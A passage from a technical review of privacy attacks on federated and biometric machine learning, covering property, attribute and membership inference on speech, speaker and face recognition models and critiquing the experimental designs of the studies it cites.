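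The attacker can also learn when a person appears in the target's data. In one experiment, one person's photographs appeared only in iterations 0 to 500 and 1,500 to 2,000, and the classifier's scores for that person were highest in those periods. An attacker who knew that the target had just uploaded holiday photographs could infer who had been on the trip.

Up to this point the attacker only observes. In the active version, the attacker adds a second output to its own copy of the model and trains the copy on two tasks at once:

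L = (1 − α) · L_task + α · L_property

It then uploads the resulting update. Averaging carries the change into the global model, which learns to separate data with the property from data without it. This makes the target's later gradients easier to separate too. In a test with one person's face, the AUC rose as α increased. (The paper prints the two weights the other way round, but it treats α = 0 as the passive attack, which is correct only with the weights as written here.) Melis and colleagues still call this attacker honest-but-curious because its messages follow the protocol. But it alters the shared model, so a system that guards only against passive observers would not stop it.

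Adding participants weakens the attack, because a fellow client sees only the sum of the others' gradients. Melis and colleagues tested groups of 4 to 30 participants in which only the target and the attacker had data with the property. The AUC for two facial traits was still around 0.8 with 12 participants but declined with more. A fellow client in a round of 400 phones would therefore find the attack much harder. A server that receives each update separately is not limited in this way, because it can examine the target's update on its own.

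The attack was also less reliable under federated averaging. With three or five participants, and with the person appearing in 80% of one participant's photographs, the attacker detected two of the four faces tested. Melis and colleagues suggest that inference fails when the model does not happen to separate the features of a particular face. A correct detection also does not show which participant has the photographs, unless the attacker knows more, for instance that a new participant joined just before the face appeared.

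### What a model is supposed to reveal

Any useful model reveals something about the data it learned from. For example, an attacker can use a gender classifier to generate a generic woman's face, because the classifier has learned what distinguishes women's faces from men's. Melis and colleagues argue that this does not violate anyone's privacy, because the generated face does not show whether a particular woman was in the training data. In their view, a privacy violation requires the attacker to learn more about the training examples than about other members of the same class.

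They illustrate the difference with a man called Bob. If Bob is one of the classes in a face recognition model, an attacker who learns that he wears glasses has learned a trait that defines the class, and it is unclear how a good model could hide that. If Bob's photographs are instead used to train a gender classifier, the classifier can work without recording that he wears glasses or that Alice appears in some of the pictures, so leaking those facts serves no purpose.

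This distinction offers little reassurance to people enrolled in face or speaker recognition, where each class is a person. Melis and colleagues note that a picture reconstructed for such a class resembles every photograph of the person, including those used in training, and they regard this as how machine learning should work. But a recognisable likeness may harm the person whether or not it counts as a feature of the class.

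Melis and colleagues hoped that future models would follow a "least-privilege" rule and learn only the features that their task requires. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, proved that this is generally impossible. Write Y for the task's label and Z for whatever the client shares, which may be an embedding or a gradient. One of their measures of Z's usefulness is the factor by which it improves the best guess of Y:

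Pr[correct guess of Y from Z] / Pr[correct guess of Y without Z]

Their theorem assumes that every input could have any of the labels, as when people disagree about the emotion in a voice. Under this assumption, Z improves the attacker's guess of at least one attribute by at least the same factor as it improves prediction of the label Y, even if the attacker already knows Y. If two labels are equally common and Z allows 90% accuracy in predicting them, the factor is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

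The attribute may be a pattern that nobody cares about. The theorem therefore rules out hiding everything except the label, but not hiding one chosen trait, such as gender.

### Gender from speech-emotion updates

Labeling a speech clip as angry, happy, sad or neutral does not require knowing the speaker's gender. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) tested whether model updates reveal gender anyway. Their emotion model is a small network with two hidden layers. Its input for each clip is either 988 acoustic measurements or an embedding from one of five pretrained speech encoders.

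The attacker sees each client's update separately and knows the training settings, but has no recordings from the clients. It simulates federated training on other collections of emotional speech to obtain shadow models, labels every simulated client's update with that client's gender, and trains a neural network on these examples. When clients take several steps, the attacker first converts the change in weights into an average gradient,

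g′ = (θ − θₖ) / (T · η)

where θ stands for the global weights, θₖ for client k's weights, T for the number of steps and η for the step size.

Feng and colleagues used three collections, attacking each with shadow models trained on the other two. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of correct guesses across the six kinds of input, where chance is about 50%.

| Collection under attack | Speakers | One gradient per update | Federated averaging |
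|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 82.0–94.7 | 78.7–93.7 |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 73.4–86.7 | 70.4–83.9 |
| MSP-Improv | 12 | 88.5–96.9 | 80.3–93.7 |

The attacker learned from one set of collections and was tested on another, so it could not succeed by recognising familiar speakers or microphones. However, the highest scores come from very few people. The researchers divided each IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv speaker's clips among ten simulated clients, so consistently misjudging one IEMOCAP speaker would lower the score by ten percentage points. The CREMA-D scores are the most dependable and the lowest. Feng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the greater variety of its speakers. Another possible reason is that the attacker had only 22 speakers to learn from in that test. If so, a larger shadow collection would improve the attack.

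Most of the leakage came from the first layer. An attacker who used only that layer's part of the update guessed correctly 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 52% to 81% for the second layer and 50% to 65% for the output layer. The gradient formula in the previous section would predict this, since the first layer's inputs here describe the voice directly. The researchers had rescaled every speaker's measurements to the same average and spread, so the attacker could not rely on women's higher average pitch and probably used how several measurements vary together.

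Federated averaging reduced the scores by a few points in most cases. But the clients took only about two or three steps each, making a single pass over small datasets in batches of 20, so the experiment provides little evidence about phones that take hundreds of steps.

### Accent, age and health from speech recognisers

Al-Ali and colleagues attacked much larger models that transcribe speech. Two of them, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks. The third, Whisper, learned from 680,000 hours of recordings in many languages. The attacker is a passive server that has the global model and a client's personalised model, which the client fine-tuned on one recording of one person. The attack works as follows:

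1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the global model on each labelled recording from a public collection. These copies are the shadow models.
2. For every array of weights in a copy, compute the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. An array containing 2, 2, 6 and 6 becomes 4, 2, 2 and 6, and an array of a million weights also becomes four numbers. For Whisper, this reduces 244 million weights to a vector z of 1,916 numbers.
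3. Average the vectors of each class c, such as native speakers, to get its centroid z̄_c.
4. Compute the vector z_s of the unknown person's model and choose the class with the smallest distance

d = ‖z_s − z̄_c‖ / (‖z_s‖ ‖z̄_c‖)

The paper describes the attack as using weight differences, but these formulas use the weights themselves. This discrepancy matters little if all the models started from the same global model, because the global model's statistics then largely cancel when the attacker subtracts one vector from another.

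The table shows accuracy in percent. Chance is about 50% throughout. Dysarthria is a speech disorder with neurological causes.

| Task | People in the data | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age: 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Accent: native or non-native | 200 | 100 | 80 | 93 |
| Gender | 200 | 64 | 63 | 46 |
| Dysarthria: yes or no | 15 | 59 | 76 | 81 |
| Emotion: calm or angry | 24 | 52 | 67 | 83 |
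| Emotion: happy or sad | 24 | 50 | 54 | 75 |
| Emotion: calm or fearful | 24 | 46 | 48 | 73 |

The samples are small, and the gender and accent tests each held out only a quarter of the people, about 50. Guessing would get at least 64% of 50 people right about 3% of the time, so the gender results for Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are weak evidence of leakage. The age test excludes everyone between 25 and 34 and uses only male native speakers, which makes it easier than estimating an arbitrary user's age.

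The emotion results for Whisper are the most convincing in one respect. Every actor recorded the same statement in both emotions, so differences between speakers or words cannot explain the results. But each update came from a single clip. If a phone trained on a week of clips, its update would combine many moods, and the signal would probably be weaker.

The dysarthria results have a more serious problem, which comes from their dataset, TORGO, a collection of recordings from people with and without the disorder. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech*, showed that the recordings of people with dysarthria are noisier. They trained seven kinds of classifier to detect dysarthria, once from the speech and once from the gaps between speech. Five were far more accurate on the gaps (78% to 100%) than on the speech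 (53% to 73%). The other two, both built on wav2vec 2.0, scored 56% to 60% on both. The updates in the federated experiment may therefore have revealed the recording conditions instead of the disorder, particularly for HuBERT and Whisper, which had the higher scores.

Al-Ali and colleagues also attacked Wav2Vec2 one layer at a time. Age was easy to infer from every layer. Some middle and late layers gave better results than the whole model for detecting dysarthria and for distinguishing calm from angry speech, but with so few people, the best of many layers would look good partly by luck.

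### Why accent leaked and gender hardly did

Al-Ali and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data each model had already been trained on. The audiobook readers were native English speakers of both sexes, so a model trained on their speech makes more errors on a foreign accent, and larger errors produce a larger and more distinctive update. A new speaker's sex does not have this effect because the training data already included both men and women.

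To test this explanation, the researchers used ten accents, including English, Arabic, Mandarin and Turkish. The attacker had 15 recordings of each accent and classified Wav2Vec2 models fine-tuned on 20 new speakers per accent. Accuracy was at least 90% for every accent, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the global model on recordings of 137 other people with these accents and repeated the attack. Accuracy fell to 20% or less for every accent.

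If this explanation is right, a developer could prevent much of the leakage by first training on a wider range of speakers, which would also make the recogniser work better for those speakers. However, the paper does not state whether the attacker rebuilt the shadow models after the global model changed, so an important alternative explanation remains possible.

If the attacker kept the old shadow models, the centroids would describe copies of the old global model, while the clients' models would be copies of the new one. The difference between the two global models would no longer cancel, and it could easily outweigh the small differences between accents. Every client might then appear closest to the same centroid, and the attack would fail even if the new updates revealed accents as clearly as before. A real server could repair the attack by fine-tuning new shadow models from the new global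 model.

The reported scores are compatible with such a failure. According to the paper, they measure precision, the share of models assigned to an accent that were assigned correctly. If the attacker assigned all 200 test models to one accent, 20 would be correct, giving a precision of 0.1.

A further test used five new accents (Japanese, Italian, German, Polish and Macedonian), with six recordings of each accent for the shadow models and 14 new speakers for testing. Precision was between 0.81 and 1.00, and the attack found 79% to 100% of the speakers of each accent. Al-Ali and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning protects only the accents it covers. But the attacker built shadow models for this test and may not have rebuilt them for the ten covered accents, so the two results could differ because of the shadow models instead of the coverage. Rebuilding them for the ten accents and running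 the attack again would show which explanation is right.

Other results fit the explanation poorly. The audiobook readers were adults, and nothing suggests that either age group was rare among them, yet the attack inferred age almost perfectly. Whisper was trained on a far wider range of speech than the other two models, yet the attack correctly inferred from its updates whether a speaker was native 93% of the time.

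Gender has also leaked from models that had already been trained on many speakers. In *Retrieving Speaker Information from Personalized Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, Mdhaffar, Bonastre and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned speech recognisers on five minutes of speech from individual TED speakers, then sorted the models into two groups by their weights, without gender labels. Groups based on the fifth layer's weights matched the speakers' genders 96% of the time. Since 72% of the speakers were men, groups unrelated to gender would have scored 72%. The recognisers also received i-vectors, the speaker summaries described in the previous section, which may have made the task easier.

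Together with the emotion experiments, this suggests that the weak gender result is due more to the limits of the attack than to a lack of gender information in the updates. Al-Ali and colleagues used one recording per model and four numbers per array, while Mdhaffar and colleagues used five minutes of audio and all of a layer's weights. A difference between men and women that raises some weights and lowers others could disappear from the four numbers.

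Something other than the voice may have contributed to the near-perfect age and accent results. All the speakers in those tests read the same English text, so slower readers produced longer recordings, and length can affect the size of an update. Recording conditions may also have differed between the groups. The paper reports no test of either possibility.

The shared text also makes the attack easier, because differences in wording don't obscure the differences between speakers. Training on a wake phrase is similar, since every user says the same words. Users of a dictation app say different things, so the attack might do much worse there.

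### Comparing attacks in one framework

Each of these studies gave its attacker different data and a different task. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, put four attacks into a single game. A secret value a is drawn at random, and the client computes a gradient on a batch of examples that share it. The attacker, who has about 1,000 labelled examples of its own for most of the attacks, then guesses a. What a stands for determines the attack:

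- In attribute inference, a is one of the features that the model receives, such as the gender column in a table of census records.
- In property inference, a is a trait that the model does not receive as a feature, such as the gender of a recorded speaker.
- In distributional inference, a is the share of the batch that has some property, in one of six bands from none to all.
- In user inference, a is the person who supplied the batch, one of five candidates.

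Li and colleagues ran attribute inference only on tabular data. The AUC for inferring gender was 0.999 on census records and 0.812 on medical records. When they removed the gender column before training, property inference on the same tables gave AUCs of 0.992 and 0.829. Removing the column gave almost no protection because other columns still contained information about gender.

The next table gives the AUC of the other three attacks on voices and faces, for an attacker who sees gradients from several rounds.

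| Data and the model's task | Property | Property inference | Distributional inference | User inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D voices, emotion | Gender | 0.897 | 0.757 | 0.681 |
| CelebA faces, smiling | High cheekbones | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.894 |
| UTKFace faces, age group | Ethnicity | 0.917 | 0.766 | – |

The columns do not strictly rank the attacks, because the batches contained 16, 128 and 8 examples respectively and the number of possible answers differed. The cheekbone result is also weaker evidence of leakage beyond the task than it appears, since high cheekbones and smiling have a correlation of 0.69 in that collection. The voice result is better evidence, because gender and emotion are almost uncorrelated in CREMA-D. However, the paper describes splitting the data by person only for user inference, so some speakers in the gender test may have been familiar to the attacker.

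For user inference, the attacker was trained on data from people who were not in the test. It then compared the client's gradient with gradients computed from other data belonging to the five candidates. It had training data from only 30 people in the voice test, compared with 300 in the face test, so the low voice score may reflect a poorly trained attacker. Li and colleagues suggest another cause, that the features used for emotion recognition do not identify speakers well. With faces, the attack found 28% of the true matches at a false-positive rate of 1%.

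Seeing several rounds usually helped. If g₁ to g_R are the gradients from R rounds, the attacker combines its guesses by

log P(a | g₁, …, g_R) = Σᵢ log P(a | gᵢ) − (R − 1) log P(a) + C

where C is the same for every possible value of a. For two equally likely values, this amounts to multiplying the odds. Three rounds that each favour "woman" at 70% give odds of (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The formula assumes that, given a, the rounds provide independent evidence. In this game, the client uses the same batch every time, so an unusual voice could mislead the attacker repeatedly and make it too confident.

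Larger batches made all four attacks more successful, because averaging reinforces what the examples share. For the gender tests, Li and colleagues filled each batch with clips from any speakers of the same gender, so averaging also blurred individual voices. A phone's clips mostly come from one person, so averaging them preserves that person's voice as well as the gender. User inference also improved with batch size, and each of its batches did come from one person.

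Li and colleagues leave record-level membership inference out of the framework because they focus on information that many examples in a batch share. They describe user inference as a generalisation of person-level membership inference, since it identifies the person instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

*Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to infer whether a person's data was used in training without seeing any client's separate update. After each round, the attacker runs samples from the person through the global model and records the loss, a measure of the model's error. These samples need not be the ones used in training. If the loss falls as far as it does for people known to be in the training data, the attacker concludes that this person's data is there too. On a handwriting dataset, the attack achieved an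 F1 score of up to 0.8, although the attacker knew the membership status of only five people beforehand. The F1 score combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of members found.

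## Testing whether a person was in the training data

Suri and colleagues could test for membership by checking the model's error, because a handwriting model predicts a character and the attacker knows the correct one. Most earlier membership tests relied on a network's last layer, since a classifier tends to give higher confidence scores to examples it trained on. Once developers discard the last layer of a face or speaker recognition network, it outputs only an embedding, so an attacker has neither a prediction to check nor a confidence score.

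Record-level tests need the exact image or recording. Li, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning*, give the example of a model that is continually retrained on a surveillance camera's pictures of passers-by. A privacy auditor would have no practical way to retrieve those pictures.

One record-level test can be applied to embeddings. It makes altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it, and checks whether the network gives them unusually similar embeddings. Li and colleagues applied it to new pictures of each person and took a majority vote. The test was right 52% to 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 66% to 70% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how the developers had altered images during training.

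### How training tightens a person's cluster

The loss that pulls each training person's embeddings together and away from other people's also affects new samples of the same people, so a person-level test can look for this effect without the original recordings. Let e₁ to eₙ be the embeddings of a person's samples and o₁ to oₘ those of other people. Two simple measures are

within-person similarity = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j

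between-person distance = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, oⱼ) over all i and j

Suppose a network that has never trained on a woman's voice gives three of her clips the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and gives a stranger's clip (0, 1). The cosines between her clips are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, which average to a within-person similarity of 0.79. Her clips' cosines with the stranger's are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and one minus their average gives a between-person distance of 0.53. A network that trained on other clips of hers might give the same three clips the embeddings (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28). If the stranger's embedding stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.92 and the distance to 1.

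A real attacker has only one of these networks, so they have to judge whether 0.92 is high by comparing it with the values for other people. But some people have tight clusters for reasons unrelated to training, such as always recording in the same quiet room.

Li and colleagues used only tightness, which they measured using both the average distance between a person's embeddings and the embeddings' average distance from their centre. They tested it on pedestrian re-identification, which means recognising the same passer-by across several cameras. They name face recognition as another application but did not test it. For each of two image collections, they trained a network on 150 people and tried to tell these people from 150 others, using pictures the network had not trained on. They trained the attack classifier on tightness values from shadow models.

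| | Market-1501 | PRID-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, new pictures only | 66.9% | 74.3% |
| Share of members found | 50.3% | 85.7% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy, exact training pictures | 91.7% | 78.1% |

The attack is more accurate on PRID-2011 than on Market-1501, but a positive result on PRID-2011 is weaker evidence of membership. It multiplies the odds of membership by 2.3, compared with 3.0 on Market-1501, because the attack wrongly flags far more non-members.

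People with more pictures in the training set were easier to detect. On Market-1501, the attack found 69% of members with at least 22 training pictures, but only 45% of those with eight to ten. Record-level attacks, by contrast, often work less well when there is more training data, because the model usually memorises each example less.

### Speaker recognition

Chen, Zhang and Song (2023), in *SLMIA-SR*, built the first such attack for speaker recognition. They replaced two measures of tightness with 103 features, of which 21 describe how similar the person's clips are to each other and 82 how far they are from the clips of other speakers, whom the paper calls imposters. The features vary in whether they compare single clips or averages, and in whether they take the mean, the spread, the highest or the lowest value. The attack has five steps:

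1. Collect recordings of speakers who resemble those in the target's training data. Divide the speakers into shadow members, shadow non-members and imposters, and hold back half of each shadow member's clips.
2. Train a shadow speaker recogniser on the other half.
3. Compute the 103 features for every shadow member and non-member. Do this twice for members, once with the clips used in training and once with those held back.
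4. Train a small neural network to tell members from non-members.
5. Compute the same features for the person in question on the target model, and apply the network.

Step 3 uses both halves because a real attacker does not know whether the target trained on any of the clips at hand. An attack trained on only one kind of clip did poorly when the mix was different.

Chen and colleagues call an attacker "white-box" if the system returns embeddings, although this attacker never sees the network's weights. The "black-box" attacker can only enrol speakers and read the similarity scores for new clips, but does almost as well, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.83 in one comparison. This is because enrolling one clip and testing another gives their similarity directly. To compare a clip with the average of a speaker's embeddings, the attacker joins that speaker's clips into one long recording and enrols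 it, which gives nearly the same embedding. With such shortcuts, one group of features needs 30 queries instead of 400. A service that returns only "accept" or "reject" would block this version of the attack.

The researchers attacked five networks on each of three collections: VoxCeleb2 (celebrity speech, mostly English), LibriSpeech (English audiobooks) and KeSpeech (Mandarin). The table gives the percentage of members found at a fixed false-positive rate when none of the attacker's clips were in the training data.

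| Network | Training loss | VoxCeleb2 at 0.1% | VoxCeleb2 at 1% | LibriSpeech at 1% | KeSpeech at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Compares embeddings | 33.5 | 58.7 | 83.5 | 28.1 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Classifies speakers | 33.8 | 64.4 | 21.9 | 11.1 |
| VGG | Compares embeddings | 16.6 | 26.4 | 45.9 | 5.0 |
| ResNet | Compares embeddings | 12.5 | 40.2 | 72.3 | 11.0 |
| RawNet3 | Classifies, with a margin | 5.6 | 18.3 | 12.7 | 9.0 |

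Earlier attacks, including one designed for face recognition, identified at most 2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate on the LSTM with VoxCeleb2. With only ten clips per person, the new attack still identified 4% to 24% of members on VoxCeleb2, depending on the network.

The 0.1% column is less reliable than the 1% column. Each VoxCeleb2 test had 1,222 non-members, so a 0.1% false-positive rate allows about one false positive, while a 1% rate allows about twelve. At 0.1%, one speaker with an unusually consistent voice could change the result considerably.

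Chen and colleagues suggest that networks trained to classify speakers leak less because their loss does not directly pull a speaker's clips together. The LibriSpeech results fit this, but on VoxCeleb2 the ECAPA-TDNN, which is also trained to classify speakers, leaked the most. Networks trained with the margin loss, now the usual choice for speaker recognition, leaked comparatively little on all three collections. KeSpeech has far fewer clips per speaker than VoxCeleb2, which may explain its lower leakage figures and would match the pattern among pedestrians.

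Men were easier to detect than women in most of the VoxCeleb2 tests. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) reports the same for speech synthesisers fine-tuned on particular voices.

Training the LSTM for longer made it better at recognising new speakers and also easier to attack. A developer could therefore reduce the leak by stopping training early, but the model would be less accurate.

The attack weakened when the shadow model was trained on different data from the target (LibriSpeech instead of VoxCeleb2) or had a different architecture. Chen and colleagues ran these tests with 40 clips per person and only the 21 within-person features. In both cases, the attack found at least 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and was right at least 60% of the time. At a 2% detection rate, a positive result still multiplies the odds that a person was in the training data by 20, but the attack misses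 98% of members.

Two features of the experiments probably make the attack look stronger than it would be against a product. First, the paper does not report splitting the data by recording, so the held-back clips may come from the same videos or audiobook chapters as the training clips, and the attack may partly detect a familiar microphone or room. Second, each VoxCeleb2 target model was trained on only 1,222 speakers, whereas Apple trained its "Hey Siri" network on 16,000. A study of face recognition suggests that the number of people in the training data matters a great deal.

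### Face recognition

In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 face recognition models to find out what determines the strength of the signal. They trained one model for each combination of three network sizes, three margin losses (including ArcFace), four training durations and five training sets. The training sets contained 1,000, 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 or all 205,990 of the people in WebFace4M, which has about four million pictures.

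The title refers to the surface on which all embeddings of length 1 lie, a sphere in 512 dimensions. The researchers measured the shape of each person's cluster on this sphere in four ways. The first is the within-person similarity defined above. The second starts from the length of the person's average embedding,

R = ‖(1/k) Σᵢ eᵢ‖

and converts it into a measure of concentration,

κ = R(d − R²) / (1 − R²)

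where k is the number of pictures and d is 512. If all the embeddings coincide, R is 1 and κ is infinite. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel and R is smaller. In the voice example above, R is 0.93 for the network that had not trained on the woman and 0.97 for the one that had.

The other two measures imitate the training loss, using the average of a person's embeddings in place of the discarded vector for that person. One compares each picture with the average of that person's other pictures. The other also uses other people's averages, so it reflects the distance between people too. Both require the margin and scale used in training, which developers sometimes publish.

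The next table gives the AUC for distinguishing people in the training set from other people in WebFace4M after the longest training. The ranges cover the nine combinations of network and loss.

| People in the training set | Best single measure | All four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

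The models from which membership could be inferred almost perfectly were poor at recognising faces. On AgeDB, the collection with large age gaps, the largest network trained with ArcFace had an EER of 26.4% after training on 1,000 people and 2.6% after training on 100,000. Adding people therefore improves both recognition and privacy, unlike training for longer. This is probably because a network with few people to separate can treat each one as a special case, while a network with 100,000 has to learn features that work for faces in general, including nearly as well for people outside the training data.

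With all 205,990 people in the training set, no comparable non-members remain, so the study cannot say how far the signal falls beyond 100,000.

Öztürk and Marcel conclude that the size of the network matters far less than the number of people. This is true across the whole experiment, but less so among the models closest to real products. With ArcFace and 100,000 people, the combined AUC was 0.69 for the smallest network and 0.79 for the largest, which is about one and a half times as far above the chance level of 0.5.

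These figures may overstate how well an attack would work with only new photographs, because the paper does not report keeping any pictures of the members out of training. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an attack using one group of features had an AUC of 0.96 with clips from the training data and 0.75 with new clips. The classifier that combines the four measures was also trained on known members and non-members of the model under attack, and an outsider would not have that information. However, an attack that uses the full embeddings might find more, since all four measures summarise each cluster in a single number. The paper gives no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so it does not show whether an attacker could confidently identify even a few people as members in the largest models.

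### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser, unlike a speaker recogniser, produces a transcript that an attacker can compare with the correct text. *The Audio Auditor* (2019) used this comparison in an early person-level test, with a shadow model to learn how transcripts differ between speakers in the training data and other speakers. Transcripts alone are uncertain evidence of membership. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) points out that an accurate transcript of a training clip may mean either that the model memorised the clip or that it transcribes speech well in general.

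Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring features for membership inference in ASR model auditing*, use the model's loss as a finer signal, since it can differ even between two clips that the model transcribes perfectly. They also add noise to the clip and measure the loss again, expecting the model's output to stay more stable for a clip it trained on. The noise is either random or adversarial. To make adversarial noise, the attacker needs access to the model's weights to calculate the small change that most disturbs the model.

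The 2024 preprint *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* gives detailed results for a recogniser trained on 300 hours of LibriSpeech. In the clip-level test, members and non-members came from the same speakers, so the attacker could not succeed just by recognising a familiar voice. In the speaker-level test, the members were unseen clips from speakers whose other clips were in the training data. The attacker judged each clip on its own. "TPR" is the percentage of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

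| Attacker's shadow model | Features | Clip AUC | Clip TPR | Speaker AUC | Speaker TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Transcription errors | 0.76 | 4.6 | 0.83 | 11.8 |
| The target itself | Losses and noise | 0.94 | 17.9 | 0.84 | 14.9 |
| Same design, other data | Transcription errors | 0.77 | 5.6 | 0.83 | 8.5 |
| Same design, other data | Losses and noise | 0.93 | 12.8 | 0.84 | 7.9 |
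| Other design, other data | Transcription errors | 0.68 | 2.6 | 0.75 | 6.6 |
| Other design, other data | Losses and noise | 0.81 | 6.0 | 0.65 | 5.7 |

Access to the loss made it much easier to tell whether an exact clip was in the training data, but hardly helped with speakers. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that this is because training reduces the loss on particular clips, regardless of who is speaking. An auditor who sees only transcripts and the model's confidence in them can therefore test for a speaker about as well as one with access to the model's internals. Neodyme's *Did You Train on My Voice?*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports a best accuracy without access to the weights of 87% for clips and 79% for speakers.

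A high AUC did not guarantee a useful test. Using only the losses and a shadow model of the same design as the target, the attack reached a clip-level AUC of 0.92 but found no members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a shadow model of a different design, the losses alone gave an AUC of 0.80 but an accuracy of only 57%. The attack still ranked members above non-members in most cases, but the cut-off that worked for the shadow model did not suit the target. An attacker who does not know the target's design has no easy way to correct the cut-off.

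The speaker-level test may also detect the audiobook chapter a clip came from rather than the speaker. LibriSpeech clips are short pieces of audiobook chapters, and the preprint does not mention holding out whole chapters. A member's new clip may therefore contain the same character names and background noise as clips the model trained on.

Self-supervised encoders such as HuBERT produce neither transcripts nor losses measured against a correct answer, so a membership test has to use their embeddings. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier attack on such encoders that scored a speaker by the average similarity between clips. Its evaluation used members' training clips, so it did not show that the attack works with new ones. Chen and colleagues applied the same score to the LSTM speaker recogniser with new clips and identified 1.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

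### When several organisations hold one person's data

In a federation of hospitals or banks, each client holds data on many people, and one person's records may lie with several clients. Suri and colleagues call this person a subject and test whether any client trained on the subject's data. Besides the attack described earlier, which follows the loss from round to round, they tried a simpler one. The attacker runs samples of the person through the final model only and counts how many have a loss below a threshold λ:

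c = number of samples (x, y) with loss(x, y) ≤ λ

A high count suggests that the person was in the training data. The attacker chooses λ using people whose membership status is known, which is easy for a client because it knows who is in its own data. The attack that observes every round did only slightly better.

The handwriting experiment simulated 16 organisations and 3,500 writers. Half the writers were members, and each member's roughly 140 characters were spread over all 16 organisations. Using new samples, the attack was right 82% of the time. It found 89% of members but also flagged about 24% of non-members, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by less than four. The study's F1 scores of around 0.8 are less impressive than they seem, because calling everyone a member scores 0.67 when half the people are members.

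The same attack failed on a model that predicts the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, where each character was treated as a subject. The attack was right 50% of the time with new lines and 51% with the exact lines used in training. The characters all use letters in much the same way, so training on one helps the model equally with all the others.

Suri and colleagues generated 720 artificial federations, in which each subject is a cloud of points, to find out what else affects the attack's success. The attack did no better than guessing in half of them, but its F1 score reached about 0.95 in others. The most successful attacks all involved data with 1,000 dimensions, records that often repeated exactly, networks with at least three hidden layers, and at least 20 rounds of training. More dimensions help the attack because the subjects' clouds overlap less. More records per subject also increased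 the risk when each organisation held data on at least 100 people.

Faces and voices have many dimensions and differ clearly between people, so they probably resemble handwriting more than the letters in Shakespeare's text. But faces and voices seldom repeat exactly, and the study tested neither.

A server may also want to know which organisations used the person's data. Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, describe a way to find out when the server has some data of its own from that person:

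1. Before federated training starts, train many models on small datasets. Half of these datasets include some of the person's data, and the other half contain only data from other people.
2. Run further samples of the person through all these models and collect the embeddings.
3. Train a classifier to tell which embeddings came from models that had trained on the person.
4. After the first round, run the same samples through each client's model and apply the classifier.

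The attack uses the first round because the server averages the clients' models afterward, so from the second round on, every client starts from a model that has already learned something about the person. Accuracy averaged over 50 people reached 88% in the best case, and the attack worked better on datasets whose subjects differed more from one another. The server needs access to each client's individual model and to the clients' training settings.

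### When members and non-members differ in other ways

If members and non-members differ in language, camera or pose, a membership test may detect that difference instead of membership. The test of Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition service in *SLMIA-SR* has this weakness. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.85, with over 26% of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They did not know whose voices Microsoft had used, so they counted the VoxCeleb2 speakers as members, because the service is designed for English, and the Mandarin speakers of KeSpeech as non-members. But a system trained on English would probably handle English speakers better even if it had never trained on the ones in VoxCeleb2. The two collections also differ in how they were recorded. The result therefore shows only that Azure treats the two collections differently, which could be true even if Microsoft's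 data included no VoxCeleb2 speakers.

Öztürk and Marcel measured how large such effects can be for faces. They used frontal and profile pictures of the same 500 people, none of whom were in the training data. Adding the profile pictures spread out each person's embeddings, which made these people look even less like members. They estimate that this alone would raise an AUC of 0.71 by 0.26, and that poor image quality would raise it by 0.22. Membership itself accounts for a difference of 0.21, from 0.5 (chance) to 0.71. An auditor who compared members' passport photos with non-members' holiday photos could therefore report near-perfect detection from a model that leaks very little.

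The test can also make the opposite error. It will probably miss a member who submits dark photographs taken from odd angles, because they will form a loose cluster.

The choice of non-members also affects record-level tests. Teixeira and colleagues point out that some earlier studies of speech recognition took all non-member clips from speakers outside the training data. An attacker can then succeed just by recognising speakers from the training data, so the reported results overstate how well the method detects individual clips.

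One safeguard is to draw members and non-members at random from the same collection, as Öztürk and Marcel did with WebFace4M. Another is to repeat the test on a model known to have trained on neither group. If the test still separates the groups, the difference lies in the data. The second check is easier for outside auditors, since only the developer knows who was in the training data.

### The same test as attack and audit

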